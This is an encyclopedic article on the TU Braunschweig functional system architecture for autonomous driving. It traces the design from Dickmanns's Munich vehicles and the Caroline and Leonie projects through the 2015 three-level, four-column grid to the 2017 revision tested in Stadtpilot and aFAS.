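# The Functional System Architecture for Autonomous Driving from Markus Maurer's Group

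## Background: earlier designs and the Stadtpilot project, to 2014

A functional system architecture for a driverless car describes the functions the car needs, such as finding its position, recognising other road users and choosing a lane, and the information that passes between them. It does not specify which sensors, computers and algorithms carry out those functions. In *Autonomous driving*, Matthaei and Maurer (2015) proposed such an architecture for vehicles on public roads, and their group at the Technische Universität Braunschweig in northern Germany later revised and extended it. Markus Maurer, who took his doctorate in Munich in 2000, directed the vehicle electronics department of the university's Institute of Control Engineering when the article appeared. Richard Matthaei was a research assistant at the same institute and worked on architectures, perception and locating a car within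 a map.

The two men restated and extended the design in a chapter of Winner, Prokop and Maurer's *Automotive Systems Engineering II* (2018). Both texts draw on Stadtpilot, a university project that drove an automated car in ordinary traffic on Braunschweig's inner ring road in 2010.

### Functional and technical architecture

A functional architecture lists the tasks and the interfaces between them, and engineers turn it into a technical architecture by choosing a particular solution for each task. Matthaei and Maurer's 2018 chapter illustrates the difference with the task of estimating the positions and speeds of moving objects around the car. This task is a function, and a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts an object's motion and corrects the prediction with each new, noisy measurement, is one technical way to perform it.

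*Compensating for the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (2022), a later paper on architectures for automated vehicles, distinguishes hardware, software, capability and functional views. These views can divide the same system differently. Some sensors process their own data, so a hardware diagram may show feature extraction, such as detecting edges or lane markings, inside the sensor. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues, 2017), the Braunschweig group's revision of the architecture, treats feature extraction as a separate function that receives raw data from the sensor, regardless of which hardware performs it.

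### The three levels of driving

In 1982 the engineer Edmund Donges named three levels of driving: navigation, guidance and stabilization. In navigation, the driver picks a route, a decision that may take minutes to hours. In guidance, the driver decides whether to pass a slow van, for example, or whether the gap at a junction is long enough. These decisions may take seconds to minutes. In stabilization, the driver constantly makes small steering and pedal corrections to hold the car in its lane at the chosen speed, and each may take no more than seconds. Other writers call the three levels strategic, tactical and operational.

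Jens Rasmussen, who studied how people operate machines, proposed a second scheme, based on whether a person solves a task by practised skill without conscious control, by a stored rule, or by working out an answer from knowledge. Ulbrich and colleagues explain that tasks at any of Donges's levels can call for any of the three. An experienced driver follows a bend by skill, while a learner on a first lesson has to think it through. Similarly, drivers navigate a daily commute by habit but have to think about the route through a foreign town. Maurer's first architecture followed Rasmussen more closely than Donges.

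### From Munich to Braunschweig

That first architecture came from Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Universität der Bundeswehr München, the German armed forces' university near Munich. The group had worked since the 1980s on cars that steer by camera. Its "4D approach" kept an internal model of each object's shape and its motion in space and time. Once the computer had settled on a hypothesis about an object, it used the model to work out where to look for that object's features in the next image, which saved a great deal of computing. The group's cars VaMoRs and VaMP became known for automatic drives on European motorways. VaMP was part of Prometheus, a European research programme in which the group worked with Daimler-Benz. Nothdurft, Hecker and colleagues note in *Stadtpilot* (2011) that the motorway systems of the mid-1990s used neither digital maps nor satellite positioning.

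Several features of the later Braunschweig plan came from work in Munich, as Ulbrich and colleagues acknowledge. Dickmanns separated recognition from behaviour. He and his colleagues also drew the flow of signals as an upside-down U, rising from the sensors to increasingly abstract descriptions of the traffic, then descending through decisions to the steering and brakes.

Maurer built VaMP as part of his doctoral work under Dickmanns. In his dissertation, *Flexible Automatisierung von Straßenfahrzeugen mit Rechnersehen* ("flexible automation of road vehicles with computer vision", 2000), he presented an overall design he had abstracted from years of practice with these vehicles. He had surveyed other groups in America, Asia and Europe and found many individual abilities but no complete working concept for a seeing road vehicle. His design has four levels. The rule-based and knowledge-based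 levels come from Rasmussen. The other two split Rasmussen's skill level into a hardware-dependent part and a hardware-independent part built on the 4D approach.

"Flexible" meant that the system sets the degree of automation during the drive instead of the designer fixing it in advance. The system bases this on what the user wants, the kind of road and how well it is currently performing. Because this requires a running measure of performance, Maurer gave every class of controller quality measures that rate its control in numbers. Perception modules likewise attach a confidence value to each object they pass on. If reduced visibility impairs recognition, the system warns the driver to take back the affected functions. The Braunschweig group's later work on monitoring a vehicle's abilities starts from much the same need to measure performance during the drive.

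### Caroline in the Urban Challenge

Stadtpilot grew out of the university's entry in the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held at a former air base in Victorville, California. The university entered in June 2006, and five of its institutes fitted out a Volkswagen Passat estate named "Caroline". Eleven of the original 89 teams reached the final on 3 November 2007.

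In *Caroline*, which first appeared in 2008, Rauskolb, Berger and colleagues (2014) describe eight main modules with predefined interfaces. They acknowledge that the modules mirrored the team's division into institutes and disciplines. Signals ran from the sensors through sensor fusion and a digital map to the driving decisions and the controls. The team avoided major loops so that each group could develop its part without disturbing the others. A watchdog program supervised the whole system and could restart any process, computer or sensor that failed.

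Caroline drove 16.4 kilometres in the final. After 2.5 kilometres it came up behind a queue of stopped traffic, pulled out to pass and got stuck in an earth bank. The team concluded that the software had classed the last car in the queue as a fixed obstacle. If so, the sensors had worked correctly and the error was at the guidance level. At 11.4 kilometres Caroline turned left without giving way to Talos, the entry from MIT. The team could not tell from the log files whether the sensors or the decision software had failed. The two cars later collided. The team never established which was at fault, and DARPA removed Caroline from the race. Nothdurft and colleagues report that it finished seventh, the best result for a team from outside the United States.

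### Leonie on the ring road

The follow-up project, Stadtpilot, aimed at autonomous driving on the whole 11-kilometre ring road around Braunschweig's inner city. Matthaei and Maurer had both joined it by the time *Der Stadtpilot* (Homeier, Matthaei and colleagues, 2009) appeared. Another paper, *Stadtpilot* (Wille, Saust and Maurer, 2010), held that the ring road demanded "completely new concepts" after the Urban Challenge. The Urban Challenge had taken place on a closed course in California where the other human drivers were professionals, whereas the ring road had lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, some of whom broke the rules, as well as narrow lanes and buildings close enough to disturb satellite positioning.

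On 8 October 2010 the team showed its new car, "Leonie", also a Passat estate, to the public. It drove a 2.5-kilometre route between Hans-Sommer-Straße and the Hamburger Straße junction at up to 60 km/h, covering more than 40 kilometres in four hours of repeated runs. It kept its lane, matched the speed of the traffic, reacted to cars merging in front and made a U-turn at an intersection. Nothdurft and colleagues report no errors or dangerous situations.

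A trained safety driver sat ready to take over at any moment, and a co-driver entered the state of each traffic light by hand because Leonie could not yet recognise it. *World first* (2010), a statement from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which had joined the project that year, instead says that the safety driver pressed a red or a green button. The engineers' paper and the university's press release both say that a second person entered the state.

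TU Braunschweig's *First automatic driving in real city traffic world wide* (2010) claimed a world first on the day of the drive, as did DLR. The engineers were more careful the following year, calling Leonie "one of the first worldwide" and the first in Germany. They also cited a *New York Times* report on Google's self-driving cars in traffic, dated 10 October 2010, two days after the Braunschweig demonstration.

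German law did not provide for such a drive. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, defined as a person, who can control the vehicle at all times. The state of Lower Saxony therefore granted special permission, based on an expert opinion from the inspection company TÜV Nord and on condition that a safety driver was aboard.

The safety concept behind the permission limited what the computer could do to the steering. The team recorded steering angles during manual driving in the city and set a maximum for each speed. Then they checked on a test site that a driver could still control the car if the steering jumped suddenly. They also capped the speed and force of the steering movement. Before the automatic mode would start, a list of conditions had to hold:

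- the driver was in the seat and belted, with all doors closed and no hand or foot working the controls;
- the estimated position error was below 40 centimetres, and the car was within 40 centimetres of its planned course;
- the data recorder was running, and every component was sending its regular sign of life.

If any condition failed on the road, the automatic mode ended immediately and control returned to the safety driver, a fallback that a vehicle without a driver doesn't have.

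The software was simple. In the October 2010 version, a central module called the Environment Information System combined the objects tracked by a laser scanner with the car's position and a digital map. The map held lane boundaries, speed limits, traffic light positions, and ready-made trajectories for each lane. The central module assigned each tracked object to a lane and looked up the next traffic light. A small decision module then chose a lane and a single target, either a vehicle or a traffic light. The control module kept the car on the stored trajectory and regulated its distance to the target.

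The university's press release listed "various laser scanners and radar sensors", but Nothdurft and colleagues describe one laser scanner for obstacle detection in the demonstration system, mounted below the front bumper with a 160-degree field of view. Positioning came from a satellite receiver coupled to inertial sensors, with correction data sent over the mobile network. Because the trajectories were stored in the map, an error in position caused an error in steering. The engineers acknowledged that the system was "highly dependent" on the position it received and that expensive equipment did not guarantee an accurate one. Lane detection might have ended this dependence, but they said it did not yet work well enough in cities. They wanted a position error below 10 centimetres and were developing a way to correct the position by matching lane markings to the map.

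In 2010, Leonie was largely localization-based, meaning that it drove mainly by locating itself in a stored map. However, Matthaei and Maurer's 2018 chapter cites the Leonie paper as an example of perception-based driving, which relies mainly on data from the car's own sensors. The same passage lists the paper "A perception-driven autonomous urban vehicle" among the localization-based designs, so the two sets of citations were probably swapped.

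### The case for working top-down

Engineers in young fields tend to build systems by adding one module after another and drawing the overall diagram afterwards. Matthaei and Maurer call this the bottom-up approach and warn that it can lead to a "dead end", a system that cannot be extended to meet the next requirement. Ulbrich and colleagues describe the result as building blocks "hacked" together into needlessly complex designs. In the top-down approach, designers start from what the whole vehicle must do. They draft a functional architecture, check it against the requirements, revise it until it covers them, and only then choose software and hardware.

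They claim that a complete plan has specific practical benefits. It shows which functions nobody has built yet. Leonie's missing traffic-light recognition was easy to notice because a person visibly filled the gap, but other gaps are harder to spot. A plan also exposes unintended loops in the flow of information. For example, if a car uses its map to decide which painted line is the lane boundary, and then uses that line to correct its position in the map, it could end up confirming a wrong position. With a plan, a developer of a small system, such as lane keeping, can also design it to fit the full vehicle later without starting again.

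Shared terms are another benefit, and the group's history shows why they are needed. Maurer's dissertation placed "situation assessment" mostly within perception. Ulbrich and colleagues observe that one of Dickmanns's publications included it in both perception and planning. Two teams, each working from a different one of these texts, could each have assumed that the other was building it.

The argument has a weakness, which Matthaei and Maurer partly concede. A list of requirements is only as complete as the experience behind it. They developed the plan from existing architectures and then checked it against the requirements, so it uses, in their words, "the experiences of various bottom-up approaches". They also accept that no check on paper can prove an architecture suitable. It could be proved suitable only if its basic structure stayed stable over several real vehicles.

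How much of the plan came from Stadtpilot is less certain. The project's papers document Leonie's dependence on position and map data, the weakness of lane detection in cities and, from the Urban Challenge, the advantage of established software frameworks over home-made ones. In *Map-relative Localization in Lane-Level Maps for ADAS and Autonomous Driving*, Matthaei, Bagschik and Maurer judged on-board perception in cities still unsatisfactory and wrote that a car that relies on a map needs a correct position in it even when the satellite signal or the map is wrong. The German abstract of the 2015 article states that the results rest partly on findings from Stadtpilot, but names none. It is reasonable to infer that Leonie's positioning problems led Matthaei and Maurer to combine perception-based and localization-based driving in one plan. There is less evidence that Stadtpilot itself had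 reached a dead end, since the 2018 chapter presents that as a general risk and gives no example from the project.

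## The 2015 architecture: three levels and four columns

Matthaei and Maurer designed their architecture for a driverless taxi in crowded city traffic. Others used the word "autonomous" for much simpler vehicles, down to a car that only follows one motorway lane. A taxi that can handle any public road can also do whatever the simpler vehicles do, so Matthaei and Maurer (2018) treat it as the case that covers all the others. The taxi belongs to level five on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, at which no human ever has to take over the driving.

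### Eight requirements

In the 2018 chapter, *Functional System Architecture for an Autonomous on-Road Motor Vehicle*, they list eight aspects that such a vehicle has to cover:

- Operating: a human being tells the vehicle what to do.
- Mission accomplishment: the vehicle carries out the instruction by planning a route, choosing its behaviour and controlling its steering, engine and brakes.
- Map data: the vehicle has maps, mainly for planning routes, and the design allows for automatic updates.
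- Localization: the vehicle knows its global pose, meaning its position and orientation on the earth, so that it can use maps and communicate with other vehicles and roadside equipment.
- Environmental perception: the vehicle detects its fixed surroundings and the road users near it, including how they move.
- Cooperation: the vehicle reacts to the intentions of human drivers and other automated vehicles, and makes its own intentions known.
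- Safety: the vehicle poses no danger above an accepted level.
- Self-perception: the vehicle monitors its own state, including its motion and what its components can currently do.

They set aside surveillance of the interior and security against misuse and manipulation. A driverless taxi, which is their own use case, would seem to need both, since no staff are aboard to notice a sick passenger and the vehicle accepts instructions by radio.

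Safety is the only one of the eight aspects that the 2015 abstract by Matthaei and Maurer omits, and none of the four columns is devoted to it. The group dealt with safety mostly in separate work, some of it on monitoring a vehicle's abilities.

### Four columns

The architecture is a grid whose four columns group related functions and each run through the strategic, tactical and operational levels. "Absolute global localization" works out where the vehicle is on the earth. "External data" holds information from outside the vehicle, chiefly maps and radio messages from other vehicles and infrastructure (V2X). "Perception" turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings and of the vehicle itself. "Mission accomplishment" plans the route, decides on manoeuvres and controls the motion.

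Many earlier designs already had the last two columns, which describe the world relative to the vehicle. A car can brake for a van standing 20 metres ahead, for example, without knowing its own global position. The first two columns use a global frame of reference because many vehicles share the same map and each sees the road from a different place. A global frame also helps where there are few features to navigate by, as in a desert.

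Matthaei and Maurer sort sensors by purpose, whereas earlier designs usually treated them all as one kind of input. Environmental sensors, such as cameras, measure the car's surroundings, and vehicle sensors measure its own motion and condition. Both kinds feed the operational level of the perception column. Data from localization sensors, such as satellite receivers, enters the grid from the side because, according to Ulbrich and colleagues, it is already at a higher level of abstraction than a raw camera image.

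Messages can enter and leave the grid at every level. A passenger sets the destination at the strategic level, an emergency vehicle can request a lane change at the tactical level, and a remote operator could in principle steer at the operational level. The vehicle can also send out what it has perceived or what it intends to do. Matthaei and Maurer call sharing perceived data "collaboration" and reserve "cooperation" for behaviour, such as giving up right of way to let someone merge. They place cooperative behaviour mainly at the tactical level.

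The architecture's designers wanted one set of modules to serve both a complete autonomous vehicle and an assistant that supports a human driver at city junctions, so a developer does not have to build every block. They call the design a hybrid of two traditions in robotics. In one, a robot senses, builds a model, plans and acts in that order. In the other, several behaviours run side by side.

### Three levels

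Matthaei and Maurer take the three levels from Donges but apply them to perception, maps and positioning as well as to driving decisions. Each level has its own accuracy and range.

| Level | Task | Information it uses | Accuracy of position | Range ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Plan the route | Road network and traffic flow | About 10–20 m (which road) | From start to destination |
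| Tactical | Assess the situation and choose a manoeuvre | Lanes, road users, their manoeuvres and intentions | About 1.5 m (which lane) | About 500 m |
| Operational | Carry out the manoeuvre and keep the vehicle stable | Exact shape and motion of things nearby | About 1 cm (where in the lane) | About 100 m |

The three scales of position come from *Lane-level positioning for in-vehicle navigation and automated vehicle location (AVL) systems* by Du, Masters and Barth (2004). They put the accuracy of ordinary satellite positioning at roughly 10 to 20 metres, the strategic figure in the table. Low-cost receivers using correction data reached about 1 to 3 metres. Much of that range is too coarse for the tactical level, so even these receivers could locate a car in the wrong lane.

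The figure of 1.5 metres is half the width of a lane. Matthaei and colleagues had derived it in 2014 for a junction assistant that warns of oncoming cars. The assistant has to assign a car 60 metres away to the correct lane, so it can afford an error of at most half a lane in that car's position. If the assistant's own car may be 0.75 metres off to the side, 0.75 metres remain for the effect of a wrong heading, which grows with distance:

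heading error ≤ arctan((1.5 m − 0.75 m) / 60 m) ≈ 0.7°

This rough estimate ignores errors in perception and errors along the lane. It still shows that orientation matters as much as position, and that a car can identify its own lane correctly but assign other vehicles to the wrong lanes.

The centimetre figure for the operational level is much stricter than any requirement Stadtpilot had set for Leonie. Matthaei and Maurer describe this level as "quasi-continuous", which suggests that the figure represents the fine, smooth resolution a controller needs rather than a specification for a satellite receiver.

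The division into three levels is still in use. SAE's standard J3016 sorts driving functions into strategic, tactical and operational classes, and *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) relies on it for its system architecture.

### A left turn through the grid

Suppose a passenger asks to go to the railway station, and the route includes a left turn across oncoming traffic at a junction with a stop sign. The destination enters the mission accomplishment column at the strategic level. Localization establishes which road the car is on, external data supplies the road network, and a search algorithm finds the best route. Ulbrich and colleagues report that in the 2015 version, the strategic level then selects the next navigation point, here the junction, and passes it to the level below.

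At the tactical level, the perception column combines lanes, signs, other road users and the car's own state into a scene, a snapshot of what is there. The lane map adds what the sensors cannot yet detect, such as the course of the lanes beyond a parked lorry. The guidance module must then have the car halt at the stop line, edge forward until it has a clear view, and wait for a gap. It helps to know which lane an oncoming car is in, because a car in a turning lane may never cross the automated car's path. If self-perception shows that the brakes are performing poorly, the module can wait for a longer gap.

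The operational level receives a target position and plans how to reach it. One method is to calculate many possible paths to the target and points close to it, then select the best for comfort or safety. The controllers turn the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking, while the sensors keep updating the positions of nearby objects.

In the mission accomplishment column, information flowed only downwards between the guidance and operational levels. The 2015 diagram had no arrow for the operational level to report back to guidance if it found no collision-free path through the gap. The group corrected this omission in 2017.

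### Two routes from sensing to action

The architecture's central idea is that information can reach the driving decisions by two routes. The shorter route runs from the environmental and vehicle sensors through perception to mission accomplishment. The longer one runs through global localization and external data. The car finds its position on the earth, looks up the map data and V2X messages for that place, and acts on them.

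Matthaei and Maurer describe what each route could do alone. With only the short route, a car could in theory reach its destination without a map, as a person can in a strange town. It could store what it saw on the first trip and use this private map on the way back. It could do this without satellites by tracking its own movement from the starting point and correcting the accumulated error whenever it recognised a place it had been before, a method called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). The longer route alone might suffice in a completely man-made environment, where maps, V2X messages and global positioning could supply everything the car needs.

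The stronger route depends on the surroundings. Ships, aircraft and desert vehicles have few landmarks nearby and depend on global position. Perception becomes more important where there are obstacles, holes, paths or road markings to detect. City streets have many such features, but lane detection there had proved unreliable in the Stadtpilot project, so the map still has a role.

Using both routes at once could provide a backup if one fails. The car can use a map to locate the lane when snow hides the markings, and a camera to detect that roadworks have moved the lane since the map was surveyed. Matthaei and Maurer write that fully autonomous vehicles "probably" need both approaches, depending on the safety requirements and on whether some information is available only from maps.

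There are further reasons for caution. The longer route detects other road users only through V2X, so it misses a cyclist, a child or an old car without a transmitter. In mixed traffic it could perhaps keep a car in its lane while the car stops, but it could hardly replace perception. The two routes may also be less independent than they look in the diagram. Matthaei and colleagues corrected a car's position in the map by matching the map with street edges and building fronts detected by a laser scanner, so a scanner failure would impair both routes. A longer route that used only satellites and motion sensors would avoid this, but it would bring back the positioning errors that Leonie had. The 2018 chapter also gives no rule for deciding which route to trust when they disagree.

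### Four poses

A vehicle that uses both routes needs more than one estimate of its position. Moore, Huang and colleagues argued in *Simultaneous Local and Global State Estimation for Robotic Navigation* (2009) that robots need both a detailed picture of their immediate surroundings and a position in a global frame, and that neither a frame attached to the robot nor one attached to the globe suits both purposes. They added a third frame that stays fixed to the local surroundings for short periods but can shift relative to the globe.

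Matthaei and Maurer kept that local pose and divided the global one into three, which gives four in all:

- The global pose is the vehicle's true position and orientation on the earth. A vehicle needs it to report the exact location of a road or lane to a central map service.
- The global map-relative pose is where the vehicle is in a shared map. It needs this pose to look things up in the map, and to update attributes of a road or lane.
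- The local pose is relative to the point where the vehicle started. Perception uses it to separate the car's own movement from that of other things.
- The local map-relative pose is where the vehicle is in a map it has built itself, for times when it has no global pose.

The first two differ because maps contain errors. If a map placed a whole street two metres too far east, a car that looked up its exact satellite position would find itself in the neighbouring lane. To match the map, it needs a position that is also shifted two metres east. But if it used that shifted position to report a new lane to the central service, the new entry would contain the same error.

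The two local poses have conflicting requirements. The pose relative to the start may drift over a long journey, but it must change smoothly. If it jumped by a metre, a parked car would appear to jump sideways. The pose in the map the car builds may jump, but it must not drift, or the same street would appear in a different place on the map after the car drove round the block. A single estimate could not meet both requirements, because correcting drift immediately would make the pose jump.

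In 2014, Matthaei and colleagues showed two ways a car can obtain a map-relative pose in practice. In the first, software extracts the centre lines of the lanes from sensor data and shifts and rotates them until they fit the lines in the map. This works well for finding the car's position across the road, but it can fix the position along the road only near bends and junctions, because on a straight road the lines fit equally well wherever the car is. In the second, satellite positioning keeps the position along the road from drifting, while the car's heading does not depend on satellites.

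### Predicting one second and ten seconds ahead

The levels also separate two ways of predicting what other road users will do. At the operational level, the vehicle extends each object's current motion, so it predicts that a car travelling at 50 km/h will be about 14 metres further on in one second. Matthaei and Maurer consider this good enough for predictions up to a few seconds ahead.

Over ten seconds the same car would cover 139 metres, but in that time its driver may stop at a light or begin to overtake. The road may also curve, in which case a straight extension of the car's motion would leave the road. For this horizon the tactical level uses the course of the lanes and assumptions about what the driver intends. If the driver is assumed to be staying in the lane, the predicted path follows the bend. Matthaei and Maurer suggest that a strategic prediction could cover minutes or longer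 and forecast traffic jams from rush hours or the start of school holidays.

The ten-second prediction is based on the assumption that everybody obeys the traffic rules, but some cyclists and pedestrians on Braunschweig's ring road did not. A vehicle therefore has to run the short prediction alongside the long one, because the short one reflects what a person is actually doing, whether or not it is legal.

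### What adaptive cruise control lacks

Matthaei and Maurer also use the grid to compare existing products with a complete autonomous vehicle. Their most detailed example is adaptive cruise control as specified in the international standard ISO 15622 of 2010. This system keeps a set time gap to the vehicle in front. The driver instructs it at the tactical level by switching it on and choosing a gap and a maximum speed. The system detects moving objects ahead, predicts the car's path from its speed and steering angle, picks the vehicle on that path and adjusts the distance to it.

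Adaptive cruise control only partly covers some boxes in the perception and mission accomplishment columns, so Matthaei and Maurer give these boxes only a coloured outline. The standard does not require the system to react to stationary obstacles, and the system does not steer. It assumes that the road is straight or has a constant curve, so at the start of a bend it may follow a car in another lane. It also has difficulty with vehicles that merge in front of it.

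The largest gap concerns traffic law. In Germany, a driver must not accelerate while being overtaken. Overtaking on the right is generally forbidden, with exceptions such as on inner-city streets, and in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h if the difference in speed is no more than 20 km/h. To obey these rules, a system needs information about lanes, the type of road and the vehicles beside it. The cruise control in the standard has none of this, so the driver has to compensate, if necessary by switching the system off.

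Navigation systems cover much of the strategic level with ordinary satellite positioning and a road map. Anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control work at the operational level using only motion sensors. Most lane-keeping systems also stay at that level because the driver chooses the lane. Even a car with all of these systems would leave the tactical level, the middle row of the grid, largely empty, so Matthaei and Maurer expected research to move towards it, especially for city driving.

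The comparison shows that the grid helps find gaps, one of the benefits they had claimed for a top-down plan. It is weaker evidence that a vehicle with every box filled would drive safely, because the same people defined the boxes and judged what belonged in them.

### A ten-second handover

Their other example is cars that drive themselves but can ask a human to take over, with a warning time that engineers were discussing setting at about ten seconds. Matthaei and Maurer argue that such a handover cannot deal with an error at the operational level, such as a lane marking that suddenly ends, an unexpected obstacle or a pothole, and that designers must place it at the tactical level.

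A calculation added here illustrates the reason. At 50 km/h a car travels 139 metres in ten seconds. The operational level covers only about 100 metres, so the car would pass everything within that range before the driver had to be ready. This happens at any speed above 36 km/h. The tactical range of 500 metres allows ten seconds' notice at speeds up to 180 km/h.

The car can thus announce a handover only for something it can foresee, such as a motorway exit or roadworks shown in the map or a V2X message. It has to handle the pothole without the driver's help. Leonie could return control to its safety driver at once because that driver was watching the road. A driver who has ten seconds to respond may be reading, and during those seconds the vehicle needs enough working perception and control to keep driving or stop safely.

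## The 2017 revision and the test of use

By 2017 the Braunschweig group had applied its architecture in two projects, Stadtpilot and aFAS. The aFAS project developed an unmanned vehicle to protect people working on motorway hard shoulders. Ulbrich and seven colleagues, including Maurer but not Matthaei, then published a revision that kept the three levels of driving and rearranged the columns.

| 2015 | 2017 | Reason for the change |
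|---|---|---|
| "Absolute global localization" and "external data" | "Localization and map provision" | Both old columns were narrower than the rest, and "external data" named a thing instead of an activity |
| "Perception" | "Environment and self perception" | Self-perception had covered little beyond the car's motion; it now includes wear, road grip and energy level |
| "Mission accomplishment" | "Planning and control" | The old name was ambiguous |
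| Communication equipment around the edge of the grid | "Communication" | One column can serve passengers, remote operators, other vehicles and infrastructure |

Some of these changes only tidy the diagram. The team wanted every block to stand for an activity, as in the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for software diagrams. A map is data, so it belongs on an arrow, and the block stands for the activity of providing the map.

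The communication column reflects a disagreement over how to treat V2X. Taş, Kuhnt and colleagues (2016), in *Functional System Architectures towards Fully Automated Driving*, had treated it as equivalent to an extra set of sensors. Ulbrich and colleagues keep it separate from the car's own sensor measurements because a radio message can be wrong or deliberately misleading, and may concern a whole road as easily as a single obstacle. This makes the diagram less tidy, because incoming messages have to run from right to left while other information runs from left to right.

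### Scenes and situations

The biggest change is at the tactical level, where perception now delivers a scene and planning turns it into one or more situations. The scene is still a snapshot of the road, its users, the car itself and the relations among them, and it does not depend on the car's goals. A real car's scene is partial, uncertain and tied to the car's viewpoint, because only a simulation can supply a complete and correct one. A situation is the part of the scene that matters for particular goals and values, plus additional information.

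When an automated car is driving in the left lane and a van is coming up in the right, the van is part of the scene regardless of the car's planned maneuver. The van matters a great deal if the car is about to move right, but hardly at all if the car stays in its lane.

This settles where "situation assessment" belongs, a point on which Maurer's and Dickmanns's texts had differed. Perception stops at the scene, and everything that depends on goals happens in planning. Planning modules can also add to a situation. For example, one module might rate the gaps in the next lane and add the ratings to the situation. The cruise control could then briefly follow the car in front a little more closely so that the automated car can reach a gap slightly ahead.

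The car selects what to transmit by radio in the same way, based on what the receivers probably need and what it may legally share. For example, it should leave out anything its cameras recorded through the windows of a house.

All this processing takes time, so for urgent corrections the tracking software sends the latest distances and speeds straight to the controllers. This shortcut goes back to Maurer's dissertation.

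### The jammed motorway exit

In the 2015 version, navigation passed only the next point on the route to guidance. Ulbrich and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a motorway exit whose lane is jammed. If guidance has only this exit as its next point, the car has to force its way into the queue, perhaps braking hard. If navigation also supplies a route through the next exit, guidance can compare a short detour with a risky lane change. In the revision, navigation therefore passes several routes to guidance.

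The example also needs information to travel upwards. In the revision, if the stabilization level finds that every path into the queue would be uncomfortable, or that none is free of collisions, it reports this to guidance, which can abandon the manoeuvre and request a new route from navigation. Control can also report problems such as sideways slip, and guidance may then choose a lane with better grip. The team says the arrow from stabilization to guidance came out of discussions with Chris Gerdes of Stanford University in 2014.

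Other groups' designs from this period commonly lacked the same connection. Taş and colleagues found no direct flow of information from the trajectory planner back to the decision module in Bertha, the car that drove the historic Bertha Benz route in Germany in 2013. They also recommended feedback from the controllers to the motion planner. The case for adding the missing connection therefore rests on more than Braunschweig's experience.

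### Colours for different errors

The detailed diagrams use colour to show which errors a piece of information may contain, a scheme similar to one in Matthaei's 2015 dissertation:

- Green information comes only from the vehicle's own internal sensors, such as those for wheel speed, and is relatively certain.
- Blue information may also contain errors from cameras, radar and other environment sensors.
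- Violet information may contain errors from the map or from the car's estimated position in it, on top of sensor errors.
- Yellow marks V2X information and the perceived features that the car uses to update maps.

The most important warning is the colour violet, which Ulbrich and colleagues give to every module that uses map data. They point out that nobody could guarantee that a map was correct and up to date, so a map error could spread through later modules into the car's decisions. The colour is meant to remind developers of this risk.

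The scheme shows the possible sources of an error but not its size, so a map that is ten centimetres out looks the same as one that is ten metres out. Yellow also covers two different things, since a message from a stranger's car deserves less trust than a lane marking the car has detected with its own sensors. Finally, the colours exist only on the drawing, while a moving car needs something like the confidence values that Maurer's perception modules attached to each object in 2000.

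### The map that confirms itself

Violet information is especially troublesome when a car helps to update the map. Suppose roadworks have moved a lane but the old markings are still faintly visible. Because the map shows the old lane, the software accepts the faint markings as its boundary. The car then reports that it detected the lane where the map shows it. The map service treats this report as new evidence, although much of the evidence came from the map itself. Similar reports from a thousand cars would make the error appear well confirmed.

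Matthaei's dissertation dealt with this by separating two kinds of scene. The "local" scene contained only what the car had perceived. The "extended" scene added map data and was used for driving decisions. Because map updates could draw on the local scene alone, the map's own content was not fed back into it as if the car had observed it.

In 2017 the team put both kinds under a single pair of blocks, one for modelling the scenery and one for modelling the scene, "with corresponding submodules". They still explain why the separation matters, and a yellow flow still carries perceived features to the map. The safeguard therefore still works if developers build the submodules separately, but the main diagram no longer requires them to. A team could follow the overall plan and still reintroduce the loop by building one scene from sensors and map together and connecting it to every arrow.

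The revision also lets map data enter earlier, by allowing stored features to stabilize lane tracking before any scene exists. Map errors would then carry over into a supposedly local scene, so the car would need to keep a second lane estimate, made without the map, for updates. Ulbrich and colleagues similarly require the car to keep the original tracking result for a moving object alongside the one it has refined with the course of the lane.

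Keeping the two sources apart also lets the car compare them. Taş and colleagues praise this in Jack, an automated car that Audi presented in 2015. They write that the car switches to a safe state when the map and the perceived surroundings disagree. They cite Matthaei and Maurer's article for this behaviour, but the article describes an architecture, not Jack's road tests, so it is weak evidence of how well the check worked in practice. The reasoning still holds, because software can't compare the two sources once it has blended them into one estimate.

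### What the two projects tested

Ulbrich and colleagues write that their architecture has been "proven to work in real world automated driving", and name Stadtpilot and aFAS. The same article mentions several parts that did not exist:

- Stadtpilot had no recognition of traffic signs or traffic lights, seven years after a co-driver had entered the lights by hand for Leonie.
- Neither project had built the road-level model that is meant to detect closed or congested roads. The road network from the stored map simply passed through unchanged.
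- Neither project had implemented alternative routes.
- Guidance could in principle offer stabilization several target positions to choose from, but both projects used only one.

The missing route alternatives matter most for judging the 2017 revision, because they were one of its main changes and no vehicle had yet used them. The team supports the change with an argument and the example of a motorway exit, which it calls a real-world issue, and points to earlier work on advising a car which lane to take.

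aFAS was a demanding test of a small part of the plan. Lorries that crash into protective vehicles on the hard shoulder are a major cause of death among German road workers, according to *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017). The project wanted to take the driver out of that vehicle. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) describes a vehicle that follows a working vehicle along the hard shoulder at no more than 12 km/h. It normally keeps about 90 metres behind and steers by the lane markings. At slip roads, which are harder for its perception system, it closes to about 10 metres and relies mainly on motion data from the leading vehicle. The aim, as *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) puts it, was to show the first unmanned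 vehicle in public traffic on German roads.

The project ended with a public demonstration in 2018. *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* ("special demands of automated driving on design"; Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes it. Engineers first tested the vehicle on a closed track, then on a new motorway without traffic, and finally in live traffic with a driver who could intervene. They also deliberately introduced faults to check whether the safety mechanisms worked. During the demonstration, nobody sat in the vehicle. The driver had moved to the leading vehicle and could do nothing to the unmanned one except stop it by radio.

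That result is stronger than Leonie's 2010 drive in one respect, because no one was at the wheel to take over. It also came more than a year after Ulbrich and colleagues had submitted their article. But a vehicle that slowly follows another along the hard shoulder has no route to plan and hardly any manoeuvres to choose, so the result provides little evidence about the tactical level, where most of the revision's new ideas are.

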